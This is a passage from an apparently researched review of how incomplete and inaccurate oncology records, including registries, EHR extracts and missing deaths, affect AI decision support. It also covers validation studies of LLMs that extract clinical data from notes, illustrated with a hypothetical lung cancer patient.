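The registry export held 13 of the items and the hospital system's coded fields held 5 more, so software that reads only coded fields could use 18 (44%). Software that also read every letter perfectly could add the 15 in free text, for a total of 33 (80%). Reading the letters this accurately would be hard, because the same skin cancer appears under an English abbreviation (BCC), a German one (BZK) and a Latin name. The text also contains misspellings and statements about what a patient does not have.

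The 8 items in neither system included personal matters, such as the wish to have children, and four medical items. The records did not systematically state whether any tumour remained after treatment, how fast the disease was progressing, how its pace was changing, or how it was spreading within a particular organ. The dermatologists ranked disease dynamics above family planning.

These medical gaps matter more because the dermatologists most wanted help late in the illness, when much depends on how the patient responded to earlier drugs and how quickly the tumour is now growing. They gave the maximum score of 10 to situations where the tumour grows back despite preventive drug treatment after surgery, and to those where the doctor must decide whether treatment can stop. They gave the decision at first diagnosis a 3.

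The Münster doctors did not always record why they chose a treatment, which is a problem for the case-based system the researchers had in mind. For example, if a doctor chose a standard drug because the patient would not travel to a clinical trial, the system would find the drug but not the reason. It might then suggest the same drug to a patient who would have been willing to join the trial.

The team deliberately chose patients with complicated histories and a lot of data. If an item appears in one of their files, the hospital can record it and the researchers know where to look for it. The hospital probably has no routine place for an item that is missing from thousands of forms. But these five files can't be used to estimate how often doctors fill in an item for other patients. A patient who had one small operation has far fewer documents, so the hospital may hold fewer than 33 of the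 41 items for many patients.

Larger audits report how often each item is available, but usually for far fewer items. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2021) covers 35,375 lung cancer patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Sex was available for nearly all patients, tumour type for 87.1%, stage for 75.9% and ECOG performance status for 30.4%. The tumour details and performance status had to be extracted from clinical notes, so the patients without a performance status include both those whose score was never written down and those whose score the extraction missed.

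Hospitals with fewer resources can have much larger gaps. *Challenges in the maintenance of an open hospital-based cancer registry system* (2024) covers a Philippine registry with 60,021 entries and 30 fields. Seventeen fields were blank in no more than 20% of entries, but five fields were almost or entirely empty. The hospital's own patient number was never missing, while the patient's city was missing in 56.9% of entries. At the Romanian centre where most biomarker results were unavailable, 71.4% of 3,764 lung cancer patients also lacked enough information to be classified as smokers or non-smokers, even though recording smoking status requires no laboratory test. *Late-Stage Presentation and Diagnostic Gaps in Romanian Lung Cancer Patients* attributes the gaps to the lack of a working national lung cancer registry, without which each institution keeps records in its own way.

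### From the chart to the database

Information in a patient's chart can be lost before it reaches the database that an AI system uses. App, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the data*, traced this loss for 30 patients with non-small cell lung cancer at one US site. They read each chart by hand, including pathology reports from other institutions and PDFs from commercial laboratories, and compared it with the hospital's cancer registry and with an extract in the FHIR exchange format.

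The team looked at six biomarkers. Five are genes (EGFR, ALK, ROS1, KRAS and BRAF) in which changes can lead doctors to choose a particular drug. The sixth, PD-L1, is a protein that doctors test for when deciding whether to use immunotherapy.

For the first 10 patients, the researchers chose people whose charts documented results for all six biomarkers (EGFR, KRAS, BRAF, ALK, ROS1 and PD-L1), so any result missing from the FHIR extract must have been lost in transfer. The extract contained 5 of the 60 results: ALK for two patients, ROS1 for two and PD-L1 for one. It had no EGFR, KRAS or BRAF results.

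The registry did better, but between 20% and 100% of results were missing from its coded fields, depending on the biomarker. Registrars had typed some of these into a free-text field for laboratory findings, and reading that field by hand recovered between 10% and 50% of the missing results.

The other 20 patients were a random sample of lung cancer cases from the registry, whether or not their charts were complete. For every biomarker test, the FHIR extract lacked at least 80% of the results found in the charts, but the registry's EGFR and ALK entries agreed with the chart in every case.

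American registry rules had required EGFR and ALK results since 2021, and App and colleagues think this is the likely reason. The comparison fits this explanation, but registrars may also find these results easier to locate than those of rarer tests. Measuring the effect of making fields compulsory requires comparing records from before and after the change.

Both systems captured date of birth, sex and race almost perfectly. Every hospital records these values in fixed fields. One patient was listed as a former smoker in the chart and a current smoker in the registry, probably because an update had not yet reached the registry.

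The percentages are imprecise because there were so few patients. The extract contained no EGFR result for any of 10 patients, but the true transfer rate could be as high as 31%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. The hospital also used an early version of FHIR (Draft Standard for Trial Use 2), and a hospital with a newer version might lose less. Still, the loss in both groups of patients was too large to be due to chance, and a system that relied on this extract would have had no EGFR result for a patient like Berg.

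Berg's result came from an outside laboratory, and hospitals often receive such documents as scans. Zhao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Contribution of Scanned Outside Documents*, point out that a significant amount of EHR data is hard to reuse because it is stored in unstructured formats, including these scans.

Quality checks in a Colombian lung cancer registry found entries coded as "no test performed" for patients whose molecular results were on file. Such entries are more misleading than blanks, which at least warn a careful reader that something may be missing. *Molecular testing, first-line treatment patterns, and survival* (2026) therefore separates patients with a negative result from those who were untested or whose status was unknown. Software that took a miscoded entry at face value might recommend a test that the patient had already had.

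Registry staff can also do this work well. In *Bridging the data latency gap* (2026), researchers checked 675 genomic test reports by hand and found that the registry data matched in 91% of cases. That is far better than anything App and colleagues found for biomarkers that registrars were not required to collect. A 9% mismatch is still large if the test result decides whether a patient gets chemotherapy.

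### Fast data and complete data

Registries take time to check and combine their sources, so some countries also publish a faster, rougher version of their data. *Validity and timeliness of cancer diagnosis data* allows a direct comparison of the two in England and Wales. The researchers had recruited 6,238 people whose family doctors had referred them for suspected cancer, and analysed the 5,461 whose investigations had reached a conclusion. Staff at 44 hospital sites recorded any cancer diagnosed within nine months, and the researchers looked for the same people in four national datasets.

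| Dataset | Cancers with a recorded stage | Agreement with the study hospitals on stage |
|---|---|---|
| England, rapid | 164 of 226 (73%) | 107 of 147 (73%) |
| England, curated registry | 290 of 291 (about 100%) | 171 of 235 (73%) |
| Wales, rapid | 53 of 122 (43%) | 40 of 46 (87%) |
| Wales, curated registry | 112 of 112 (100%) | 81 of 98 (83%) |

The share of cancers with a recorded stage stayed about the same in each rapid dataset between 2022 and 2023, so delay alone did not explain the missing stages. Curators had to find them or work them out from other documents.

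The English registry had recorded all its cancers about 13 months after the patients joined the study, but the stages were not final until 16 months and the precise tumour types until 21 months. A developer can still train a model on past patients despite this delay. Berg cannot wait that long for her first treatment, so a system that advises her on it would have to use either the rapid data or the hospital's own record.

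The figures near 100% also overstate how complete registry data usually are. The researchers counted a stage of "uncertain" as complete, and the English registry had received extra money to speed up its work for this study. In an ordinary annual report, stage was complete for 71.8% of cancers in the English registry and 81.1% in the Welsh one. The English figure is slightly below the 73% in the rapid dataset, although the two cover different groups of patients. Without the extra funding, the curated registry's advantage might be much smaller.

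More complete data did not agree better with the hospitals' data. In England, agreement on stage was 73% for both datasets. Some of the disagreement comes from timing rather than error. A hospital may have staged the tumour from scans before surgery, while the registry also used the tissue that surgeons removed, and research staff sometimes filled in their forms before doctors had finished staging. The researchers think the registry is more likely to be right because its entries go through many checks before registration is complete, but they did not investigate which source was correct.

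Agreement was also lower when the comparison was more detailed. The hospitals and the English registry recorded the same cancer site in 96% of cases, but exactly the same combination of T, N and M codes in only 51%. For tumour type, they agreed on the broad group in 83% of cases and on the exact code in 60%. An AI system that needs only the cancer site, such as lung, could use either source, but its input would be much less reliable if it had to distinguish stage IIIA from stage IIIB.

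*Real-world evidence on data quality in precision oncology platforms* (2026) compared the tumour registry at a US centre with the hospital's EHR and found similar results. The patient's sex matched wherever both sources recorded it. Stage and TNM codes matched for 72.8% of patients, differed for 17.0% and were missing for 10.2%. Excluding the missing cases, as the British researchers did, raises agreement to 81%.

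### Who has a complete record

The largest audit uses the National Cancer Database, which collects records from US hospitals accredited by the Commission on Cancer. In *Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database*, Yang, Khera and colleagues (2021) studied almost 4.5 million people diagnosed with lung, breast or prostate cancer between 2006 and 2015. They selected 63 variables that registrars should have been able to fill in, and counted a record as incomplete if any of them was blank or "unknown".

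| Cancer | Patients | Incomplete records | Alive after two years, complete record | Alive after two years, incomplete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small cell lung | 1,198,749 | 71.0% | 51.6% | 33.2% |
| Breast | 2,120,775 | 54.7% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Prostate | 1,158,635 | 39.7% | 95.6% | 91.0% |

The 71% figure makes the records seem less complete than they are, because it includes every patient missing even one of the 63 variables. If each variable were present for 98% of patients and the gaps were independent, only 28% of patients would have all 63, almost exactly the share that Yang and colleagues found in lung cancer. Their counts also show that about 94% of the lung cancer patients had a recorded overall stage between I and IV.

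The choice of variables also changes the result. When the researchers instead used only variables that were missing for between 1% and 20% of patients, the share of incomplete records fell to 52.0% for lung cancer but rose to 69.9% for breast cancer and 60.5% for prostate cancer, so lung cancer went from the highest share of the three to the lowest.

Among patients with lung cancer, 46.8% lacked at least one value that identifies the tumour, 35.1% lacked one that concerns its stage, 16.0% had gaps in treatment data, and 13.0% had gaps in demographic data. These gaps overlapped only a little. The share of patients with a complete record was 29%, compared with the 25% expected if the gaps were independent. A developer who deletes every incomplete record will therefore lose many patients who are missing only one value.

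Patients with incomplete lung cancer records were 18 percentage points less likely to be alive after two years than those with complete records. Much of this gap comes from more advanced disease, since 44.1% of patients with incomplete records had stage IV cancer, compared with 23.9% of those with complete records. But survival also differed within stages. Among patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs, 63.2% of those with complete records were alive after two years, compared with 51.5% of those with incomplete records. Among patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, the figures were 15.0% and 13.1%.

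The pattern was reversed in the other two cancers, where the gap was larger for metastatic disease than for early disease. In breast cancer it was 0.4 points for early disease and 4.5 for metastatic disease, and in prostate cancer it was 1.1 and 16.7 points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that some records are incomplete because advanced cancer needs more complicated care, which is harder to document, and because patients who move between hospitals leave part of their record at each one. They do not think that missing data itself shortens survival. Surgery may also affect completeness, because an operation produces a pathology report with the tumour's size and lymph node status. About half of the lung cancer patients with complete records had an operation on the tumour, compared with 21.0% of those with incomplete records.

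These values are not missing completely at random, and some may be missing not at random (MNAR). The pattern was reversed in Paris, where there were more deaths among patients with a recorded performance status. A developer therefore cannot assume that a missing value indicates a sicker or a healthier patient, because that depends on the field, the hospital and the reason values are recorded.

The effect on a model could be large. About 38.5% of all the lung cancer patients were alive after two years. A developer who kept only complete records, as researchers using such databases commonly do, would train the model on a group in which 51.6% were alive. Including stage as a predictor would correct part of this error, but the differences within stages suggest that some would remain.

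Between 2006 and 2015, the share of incomplete records fell from 81.8% to 67.1% for lung cancer, from 78.1% to 46.5% for breast cancer and from 50.7% to 31.8% for prostate cancer. Today's registries may be better still, but training data that spans many years would include the older, poorer records.

### Deaths that never reach the record

Survival figures depend on hospitals knowing who has died. Researchers check this by comparing medical records with the National Death Index, the most complete source of US deaths. *Development and Validation of a High‐Quality Composite Real‐World Mortality Endpoint* (Curtis, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) reports this comparison for patients whose records came from Flatiron Health, a company that compiles oncology data. For advanced non-small cell lung cancer, the coded fields of the EHR contained 66% of the deaths, and adding Social Security and commercial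 death records raised this to 91%.

Other American data are in the same range as that improved version. Healthcare Brew's *EHRs don't always capture patient deaths* describes a 2023 test by COTA, another oncology data company, whose records held about 88% of the deaths in the index. COTA's chief medical officer, C.K. Wang, said doctors have little incentive to find out about deaths outside the health system. Both companies make money from such data, so they have a reason to present them favorably, but the comparison with an outside index limits how far they could do so.

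Missing a third of deaths inflates survival estimates far more for cancers with low survival than for those with high survival. Suppose 25% of patients with one cancer survive for a given period. If the records miss 34% of the deaths and everyone without a recorded death counts as alive, survival appears to be 50.5%. For a cancer that 90% of patients survive, the same error raises the figure only to 93.4%.

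*Benchmarking oncology EHR data against SEER*, by the health data company Truveta, compares the company's records with SEER, the US government's cancer registry programme. Survival was similar for breast, prostate, bladder and cervical cancer, but in Truveta's data it was 8 points higher for colorectal cancer and 26 points higher for lung cancer. Deaths missing from Truveta's records could explain the higher survival, but so could differences between the patients, for example if Truveta's were fitter or had earlier disease.

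### Patients with poorer records

Yang and colleagues published counts that let readers calculate the share of each group with an incomplete record, among patients whose ethnicity, race or insurance was known.

| Group | Lung | Breast | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.4% | 53.8% | 38.4% |
| Black | 73.4% | 56.5% | 40.3% |
| Non-Hispanic | 69.1% | 51.8% | 35.4% |
| Hispanic | 74.3% | 60.5% | 40.7% |
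| Private insurance | 71.1% | 56.3% | 37.9% |
| No insurance | 76.0% | 59.4% | 45.0% |

The differences between groups all point in the same direction, but most are modest. The difference by stage is much larger. Among patients with lung cancer, 81.9% of those with stage IV disease had an incomplete record, compared with 54.1% of those with stage I. The table's figures are not adjusted for stage, so part of the difference between groups may come from how late their cancers were found.

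Missed deaths are also unevenly distributed among patients. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (2019) examined 10,195 people with advanced non-small cell lung cancer and found that the database had missed 639 of 6,796 deaths. Those 639 patients were more often Black, less often white, and more likely to live in the western United States than other patients. They also had shorter follow-up and more often had no recorded treatment. Some had probably gone elsewhere for care, so the database captured neither their treatment nor their death. The paper describes these differences as modest. COTA found that its records were least likely to contain the deaths of patients aged 18 to 29.

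How often a patient sees a doctor makes a larger difference to how complete the record is. At Mass General Brigham, about half of the lung cancer patients had at least one recorded body mass index, but only 8.4% of those with fewer than 10 days of visits did. Yang and colleagues likewise found more gaps among patients with no other serious illness, who may have had fewer appointments. A model may therefore have the least data on people who were healthy until their cancer appeared.

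An audit of existing records cannot detect people who have no record at all. Researchers from the US Census Bureau and the University of North Carolina compared medical records, not only those for cancer, with census data. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts* (2026) reports that the records leave out people who did not seek care, more of them men than women, and people who could not get it, such as the uninsured.

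In the study of 675 genomic reports, errors in the registry had almost nothing to do with patients' demographics, whether they lived in a rural area or how well off their neighbourhood was. The only predictor of an error was an unknown result for the progesterone receptor, a standard breast cancer test, which suggests that incomplete charts were to blame. However, all of these patients had had a genomic test, and poorer patients may drop out before that point, so the finding may not extend to people who were never tested.

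### From a gap to wrong advice

None of these researchers ran a decision support system on the records they audited, and a count of gaps is a poor guide to how many recommendations would be wrong. Yang and colleagues counted a record as incomplete if it lacked either stage or place of residence, though a missing stage could be decisive for a treatment recommendation and a missing place of residence irrelevant. A tumour board member may also remember a missing detail and supply it in seconds, but nobody is there to do so when software runs overnight.

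Grüger and colleagues describe a 2005 study outside oncology in which Berner and colleagues analysed doctors' dictated notes and a tool that assessed the risk of stomach and bowel bleeding from anti-inflammatory painkillers. The tool worked best when the notes were complete and accurate.

Researchers could run a similar test in lung cancer with the patients whom App and colleagues followed. They could give the same system each patient's full chart and then the FHIR extract, and ask specialists who had read the chart to judge both sets of advice. For someone like Berg, the extract would not show the EGFR mutation. The system might then recommend chemotherapy, or it might flag the missing result and prompt her oncologist to look for it.

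## Validation studies of extracting data from clinical notes

If Berg's EGFR result exists only in a PDF, software that reads the PDF could pass the result to a decision support system without her hospital changing how it keeps records. At Münster, free text held 15 of the 41 relevant items that coded fields lacked, so accurate extraction would make poorly structured records a much smaller obstacle.

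*Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology*, a 2025 review of 24 studies, found mixed results. Newer studies help explain this by showing that accuracy varies widely between data fields and depends on the human answers researchers use to score the software.

### From a pile of documents to a coded value

The software first needs the right documents. The 5,939 patients in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, the UNC Health study, had almost 1.7 million reports. LLMs become less accurate when their input is very long, so the researchers kept only five types of report, dated from 60 days before diagnosis to a year after it. This cut the median from 202 reports per patient to 39. The researchers took the diagnosis date from the registry, but for a new patient the software would have to find it.

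Scanned pages must then be converted to text. A Manitoba study, *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* (2025), excluded radiology and pathology reports because they were PDFs, and conversion could merge separate columns into one line. But in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract Prognostic Pathology Features in Ewing Sarcoma* (2026), an LLM correctly extracted most tumour marker results from reports in which conversion had left stray characters and misaligned text.

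Next, the software looks for passages that mention the fact to be extracted. *HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that cuts notes into short passages and searches them in two ways. One search matches exact patterns, such as drug names. The other ranks passages by how close their meaning is to a question, such as when a laboratory last tested the BRAF gene. The system keeps about 4 passages for a biomarker result and 16 for an operation, because mentions of surgery are more scattered.

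An LLM has to interpret the wording of clinical notes. "No evidence of liver metastases" means that none were found, and "EGFR pending" means that the test result is not yet available. Dates are harder to interpret. In an invented example from Gupta and colleagues, a note gives September 2020 as the planned end of treatment, but lung inflammation forces the patient to stop in December 2019. Software that records the planned date as the actual end date is wrong by nine months.

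The answer also has to be given as a code. For Berg, "multiple liver metastases" must be recorded as M1. In the UNC study, smaller models often returned a description of a code instead of the code.

Values extracted from different documents may then conflict. HARMON-E uses fixed rules to merge duplicates, reject impossible values and choose between contradictory ones, for instance by keeping the most recent. That rule could select the wrong value for Berg, since the letter describing her as EGFR-negative may be newer than the laboratory report showing the mutation.

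Each extracted value needs a link to its source so that a doctor can check it. HARMON-E highlights the sentence it used. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a prostate cancer study, attaches the source document's identifier to every value.

Errors accumulate across extraction steps. If software finds the right passage for 95% of values and correctly codes 95% of those passages, about 90% of the values will be correct (0.95 × 0.95), assuming the errors are independent. With six such steps, about 74% would be correct. Real errors probably cluster in the most confusing notes, which would reduce the loss, and a later step can sometimes correct an earlier mistake.

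Researchers can miss information lost in earlier steps if they check only the last one. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (2026), a study of swelling caused by lymph fluid, used an LLM to summarise the notes and then extracted values from the summaries. Reviewers found that the value for pneumatic pump use was correct for all 50 patients when compared with the summaries, but correct for 23 of the 25 patients whose original notes they also checked.

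### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose software searches the notes of 200 lung cancer patients for an EGFR mutation, and an expert finds one recorded for 40 of them.

| | Expert finds a mutation | Expert finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports a mutation | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Software reports none | 4 | 151 | 155 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision is the share of reported mutations that are correct, here 36/45, or 80%. Recall is the share of recorded mutations that the software finds, here 36/40, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two, and is low if either one is low:

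$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.90}{0.80 + 0.90} \approx 0.85$$

F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, but one may be more harmful than the other. A missed mutation could keep Berg from getting a targeted drug, while a falsely reported one could lead to another patient getting a drug that is unlikely to work.

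Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 187/200, or 93.5%. It can make software look better than it is when most of the correct answers are "no". A program that reported no mutation for anyone would be 80% accurate but miss all 40 patients who have one.

In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) tested five LLMs that ran on University Hospital Basel's own computers. The models read 300 German scan reports and stated whether each relevant part of the body contained a metastasis. The best model, gpt-oss:120b, was right 97.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% for medical students and doctors. This gap was within the five percentage points that the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

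However, the correct answer was "absent" for 2,441 of the 2,634 items. A program that always answered "absent" would have scored 92.7% and fallen less than a point short of passing. The gap between gpt-oss:120b and the humans was wider on F1, where the model scored 81.8% and the humans scored 89.1%. The published figures imply that the model missed about 49 of the 193 metastases, or a quarter. If it missed Berg's liver deposits, a decision support system could classify her cancer as an earlier stage than it is.

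### Easy fields and hard ones

HARMON-E had the most thorough test of a full pipeline. Gupta and colleagues used the records of 2,250 people with melanoma, with about 180 documents per person and hundreds of institutions represented overall. They developed the system on half of the patients and tested it on the other half, comparing its output with data that professional abstractors had collected from the same records. The table shows results for five of the 16 groups of fields.

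| Information | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Medication | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Stage | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Recurrence | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Imaging | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Biomarkers are easy to extract because a laboratory reports the result in a sentence or two with few variations, whereas evidence of recurrence may emerge over several weeks from a scan, a biopsy and a doctor's judgement. The system rarely reported a recurrence that had not happened, but it missed about a quarter of the recurrences in the reference data. By contrast, it sometimes overcounted scans by treating several mentions of one as separate scans.

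The date of recurrence had an F1 of only 0.77, which rose to about 0.89 when dates up to 14 days off counted as correct. The F1 for the end date of a drug rose from 0.85 to about 0.92 with a margin of 7 days. Errors within these margins could matter if a system has to decide whether the tumour grew before or after the drug was stopped, but not if it only needs to know roughly how long the patient took the drug.

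The fixed rules for reconciling conflicts raised the average F1 across all fields from 0.86 to 0.93, mainly by raising precision from 0.82 to 0.94. When the researchers instead put each patient's notes into a single GPT-4o prompt, F1 was 0.74. This was a weak comparison because they cut off the notes at a fixed length, which may have removed some of the answers. Several of the researchers work for Triomics, which built HARMON-E.

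The UNC researchers tested a simpler approach on more kinds of cancer. They gave five LLMs the official coding instructions, but no worked examples, and asked them to extract eight registry fields. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, had F1 scores of about 0.8 for tumour grade, a broad measure of stage, and which side of the body the cancer was on. Scores for fields with dozens of possible codes were only slightly lower, averaging 0.77. The models did much worse on dates, getting about 55% exactly right and 85% within 30 days. Claude cost about 45 times as much to run as the other models, often for a modest gain.

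These scores are lower than HARMON-E's, but the two studies differ in almost every respect, including the cancers studied and the definition of stage. HARMON-E also had separate instructions for each type of information, which its developers had refined on more than a thousand similar patients. A hospital that simply gives an LLM its notes should probably expect results closer to UNC's.

Response to treatment was the hardest task in the Basel study. The models had to decide from one scan report whether the cancer had shrunk, stayed stable or grown, or whether the question did not apply. The best model was right for 78.3% of reports, compared with 86.0% for the human coders. When the researchers reduced the question to whether the cancer had progressed, the models missed few cases but raised many false alarms. Between 70.0% and 77.5% of the progressions they identified were real, compared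 with 96.6% for the humans. A decision support system that relied on the models' answers might recommend stopping drugs that were still working.

Neither the Basel models nor the human coders had earlier scans or clinic notes. The researchers expected larger commercial models to do better. All the models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, so their scores probably understate what current software can do, especially on tasks that need reasoning.

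*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compared extracted values with expert annotations for 60 variables. Accuracy was above 0.95 for laboratory values, between 0.85 and 0.95 for lines of treatment (the successive drug regimens a patient receives), and between 0.40 and 0.95 for exact dates. Errors in the lines or their dates could scramble Berg's treatment history.

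A performance status score is of little use without a date. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) tested an LLM on radiotherapy notes. The LLM matched all the human entries for tumour site, but only 17% of those for the date of the first ECOG performance status score. Much of this disagreement was due to omissions in the human entries. Humans had left the field blank in 24 cases, and in 23 of those the LLM had found a score in the notes. The LLM also got some dates wrong, giving 1 January 1901 instead of 15 March 2023 for one patient.

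### Moving to a second hospital

Software may do worse at another hospital, where doctors use different templates and abbreviations. HARMON-E used documents from many institutions but balanced the two halves of its data by health system, so the test included new patients but not necessarily unfamiliar styles of record-keeping.

*Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* (2025) tested a model on 60 reports from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York that were not used in its training. The model identified the type of cancer in 89% of reports and the stage in 70%. Each of the six cancers had only ten reports, so one more mistake would change the accuracy for that cancer by ten percentage points.

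*A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival* (2025) reported better results for progression in metastatic breast cancer. At a second health system, its software reached an F1 of 92.5% for the first progression in 61 patients, but it wrongly reported a progression for about one in five of the patients who had not had one. The researchers also excluded two patients from the score because the software had no access to the documents that described their progression. Excluding them is reasonable when judging the software, but a doctor using it would still have received wrong answers for those patients.

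The 60-variable study also tested extraction on 14 documents from four other institutions. Accuracy was 89.5% for drug names and 87.0% for doses, compared with more than 90% for both at the original site. None of these tests suggests that accuracy drops drastically at a new hospital, but they are too small to rule out a substantial drop for a particular variable.

### Filling in tumour board forms

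Extraction comes closest to decision support when it prepares a case for a tumour board. Oncotimia, a system from the Spanish company Bahía Software, fills in a lung cancer form with the patient's ECOG score, tumour type, biomarkers, spread and earlier treatments. *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA* (Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues, 2026) tested the system with six LLMs on ten invented Spanish patient histories. The best model filled in 80% of fields correctly and the worst 72.1%. Most models took about 20 seconds per form.

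The evaluation doesn't report which fields were wrong, so its average error rate of one field in five is hard to interpret. An incorrect EGFR result would change Berg's treatment, but an incorrect smoking history rarely would. One error can also cause others, because the form opens its section on past chemotherapy only if the answer to an earlier question is "yes". A wrong "no" would therefore omit the drugs, their purpose and their dates.

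Real records may be harder to extract data from than these ten histories, which an LLM wrote using a single anonymised patient's history as a template. A second LLM, itself one of the six tested, looked for contradictions and missing information. The researchers corrected the problems it found, and an oncologist made the final check. This process removed many of the defects that make real charts difficult.

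*VISTA Architect* (2026) used real records from 1,180 patients with chest cancers and extracted 15 facts that matter to a tumour board. The researchers deleted everything dated after the board's meeting, so the software could not use information from later events. The software extracted every patient's date of birth and sex correctly. The system included GPT-5, and a separate copy of GPT-5 scored the answers. Clinicians checked that scoring for 30 patients. Their check is important because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, but 30 patients is a small sample for finding rare errors.

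### When the human answer is wrong

Experts often disagree about what a record shows. In a Basel study, two people independently read each of 400 reports. They agreed on 96.6% of the questions about metastases and 91.5% of primary diagnoses, but only 76.2% of treatment responses. The reports were often vague or gave no clear conclusion.

Errors in the reference limit measured accuracy. If the reference is wrong for 10% of patients, perfect software scores 90%. Software that is right 90% of the time would score about 82% on a yes-or-no question, assuming its errors are independent of those in the reference, because the two agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%).

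The Basel design also favoured the human coders. When both gave the same answer, that answer became the reference, and a senior oncologist decided only the remaining cases. The coders agreed on treatment response in about 76% of cases, so they were certain to score at least that much. They could not average much more than 88%, because at most one of them could be right when they disagreed. Their score of 86.0% is close to that maximum and is weak evidence of how often they judged the patient's condition correctly.

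Two senior oncologists later reviewed the cases in which gpt-oss:120b disagreed with the reference, without knowing which answer came from the model. They changed the reference in 16 of 64 disagreements about metastases and 14 of 64 about treatment response. With these corrections, the model came within the five-point margin on treatment response. But the oncologists did not review cases in which the model and the reference agreed, so they could not find errors the two shared, and their corrections could raise the model's score but not lower it.

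Other studies also suggest that reference data can contain errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes RadOnc-GPT, which looked for cancer recurrence and for bone damage from radiotherapy in 895 patients. Most of its disagreements with the hospital registry were registry errors, and its accuracy after expert review was about 95%. In the HARMON-E study, reviewers examined 13,609 values from patients for whom the system and the reference disagreed most. They approved 94.1% without changes, which suggests that some of the system's apparent errors were correct. UNC used its registry without such a review, so its F1 scores may be too low.

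Some disagreement comes from how progression is defined. *Overview of approaches to estimate real-world disease progression in lung cancer* (2023) found that some studies looked for progression only in clinical notes, while others also used scan or pathology reports. Flatiron Health counts a progression only if the treating clinician confirms it, according to Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025). If Berg's radiologist reports a larger tumour but her oncologist thinks it is inflammation, software that records a progression is correct under a definition that accepts the scan report alone, but not under Flatiron's.

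A fairer comparison scores the software and a human against a second human who worked separately, so that the same ceiling applies to both. Flatiron Health did this for progression in 14 types of cancer, and the LLM's F1 scores were similar to the human abstractors'. Similar scores do not mean that either the LLM or the abstractors were usually right.

### From extracted data to predictions

An extraction error matters only if it changes a system's recommendations. In *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each extracted field with expert abstraction, looking for implausible or contradictory values, and running the same analysis on extracted and human-abstracted data to see whether the results differ. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* explains that the last check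 is necessary because a field can be accurate on average but less accurate among the patients who matter for a particular question.

*Extending the Validation of Accuracy* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) applied all three checks to British prostate cancer records. In 587 patients, the LLM's F1 scores for diagnosis dates were within 2.6 points of the human abstractors', allowing a 30-day margin. Among patients with advanced disease who had received certain hormone-blocking drugs, median survival was 44.8 months in the LLM's data and 42.3 months in the human data. For patients who had received taxane chemotherapy, the medians were 37.1 and 37.0 months. The 14-cancer study, *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025), also reports nearly identical estimates from LLM and human data of how long patients lived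 without progression. Both studies come from Flatiron, which sells data of this kind.

These results are reassuring for research on groups, but errors that cancel out in a group can still harm individuals. If software dates half of all progressions a month too early and the other half a month too late, the median may barely change even though every patient's record is wrong.

A better test for decision support would be to train the same prediction model twice, once on extracted data and once on manually abstracted data, and compare the two versions' predictions for the same new patients. Few studies have done this. Researchers more often build a model from LLM-extracted features and report how well it predicts outcomes, as *Leveraging Large Language Models and Survival Analysis for Early Prediction* (2026) did with breast cancer notes. Such results cannot show how much extraction errors reduce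 the model's accuracy.

Giving noisier, software-extracted inputs to a model built on manually extracted data would tend to make its predictions too extreme, as with the tumour diameters. A model trained on past patients labelled by software that finds only 74% of recurrences would underestimate the risk of recurrence, just as a model underestimates the risk of death when a hospital misses deaths.

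### Information that nobody wrote down

Software can extract Berg's EGFR result and her M1 code, but whether it can extract her performance status depends on what her oncologist wrote. It can copy the score if the note contains "ECOG 1", but if the note records only that she does her own shopping and tires on the stairs, an LLM can only estimate one. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, the Essen researchers had an LLM score patients' physical condition from their notes and compared the results with coded ECOG scores. Such an estimate may be useful, but the record should label it as an estimate because her oncologist never gave that score.

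If the notes don't describe how Berg copes with daily life, a better model will not help, just as it could not supply the 8 items missing from both systems at Münster. Better extraction can still show how many values are truly missing. In the radiotherapy study, nearly all the ECOG scores that seemed missing were in the notes, so counting blank fields would have greatly overstated how often doctors failed to record a score.

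An LLM may also supply a value that is not in the chart. Aaron Cohen, who leads oncology research at Flatiron, told Diagnostics World News (2025) that LLMs predict the next word, and that it takes careful prompting to make them find a value in the chart instead of predicting it. At UNC, the larger models usually returned nothing when they lacked enough information, while the smaller ones were more likely to guess. The researchers counted both empty and wrong answers as errors, although an empty answer is much safer for a doctor choosing a drug.

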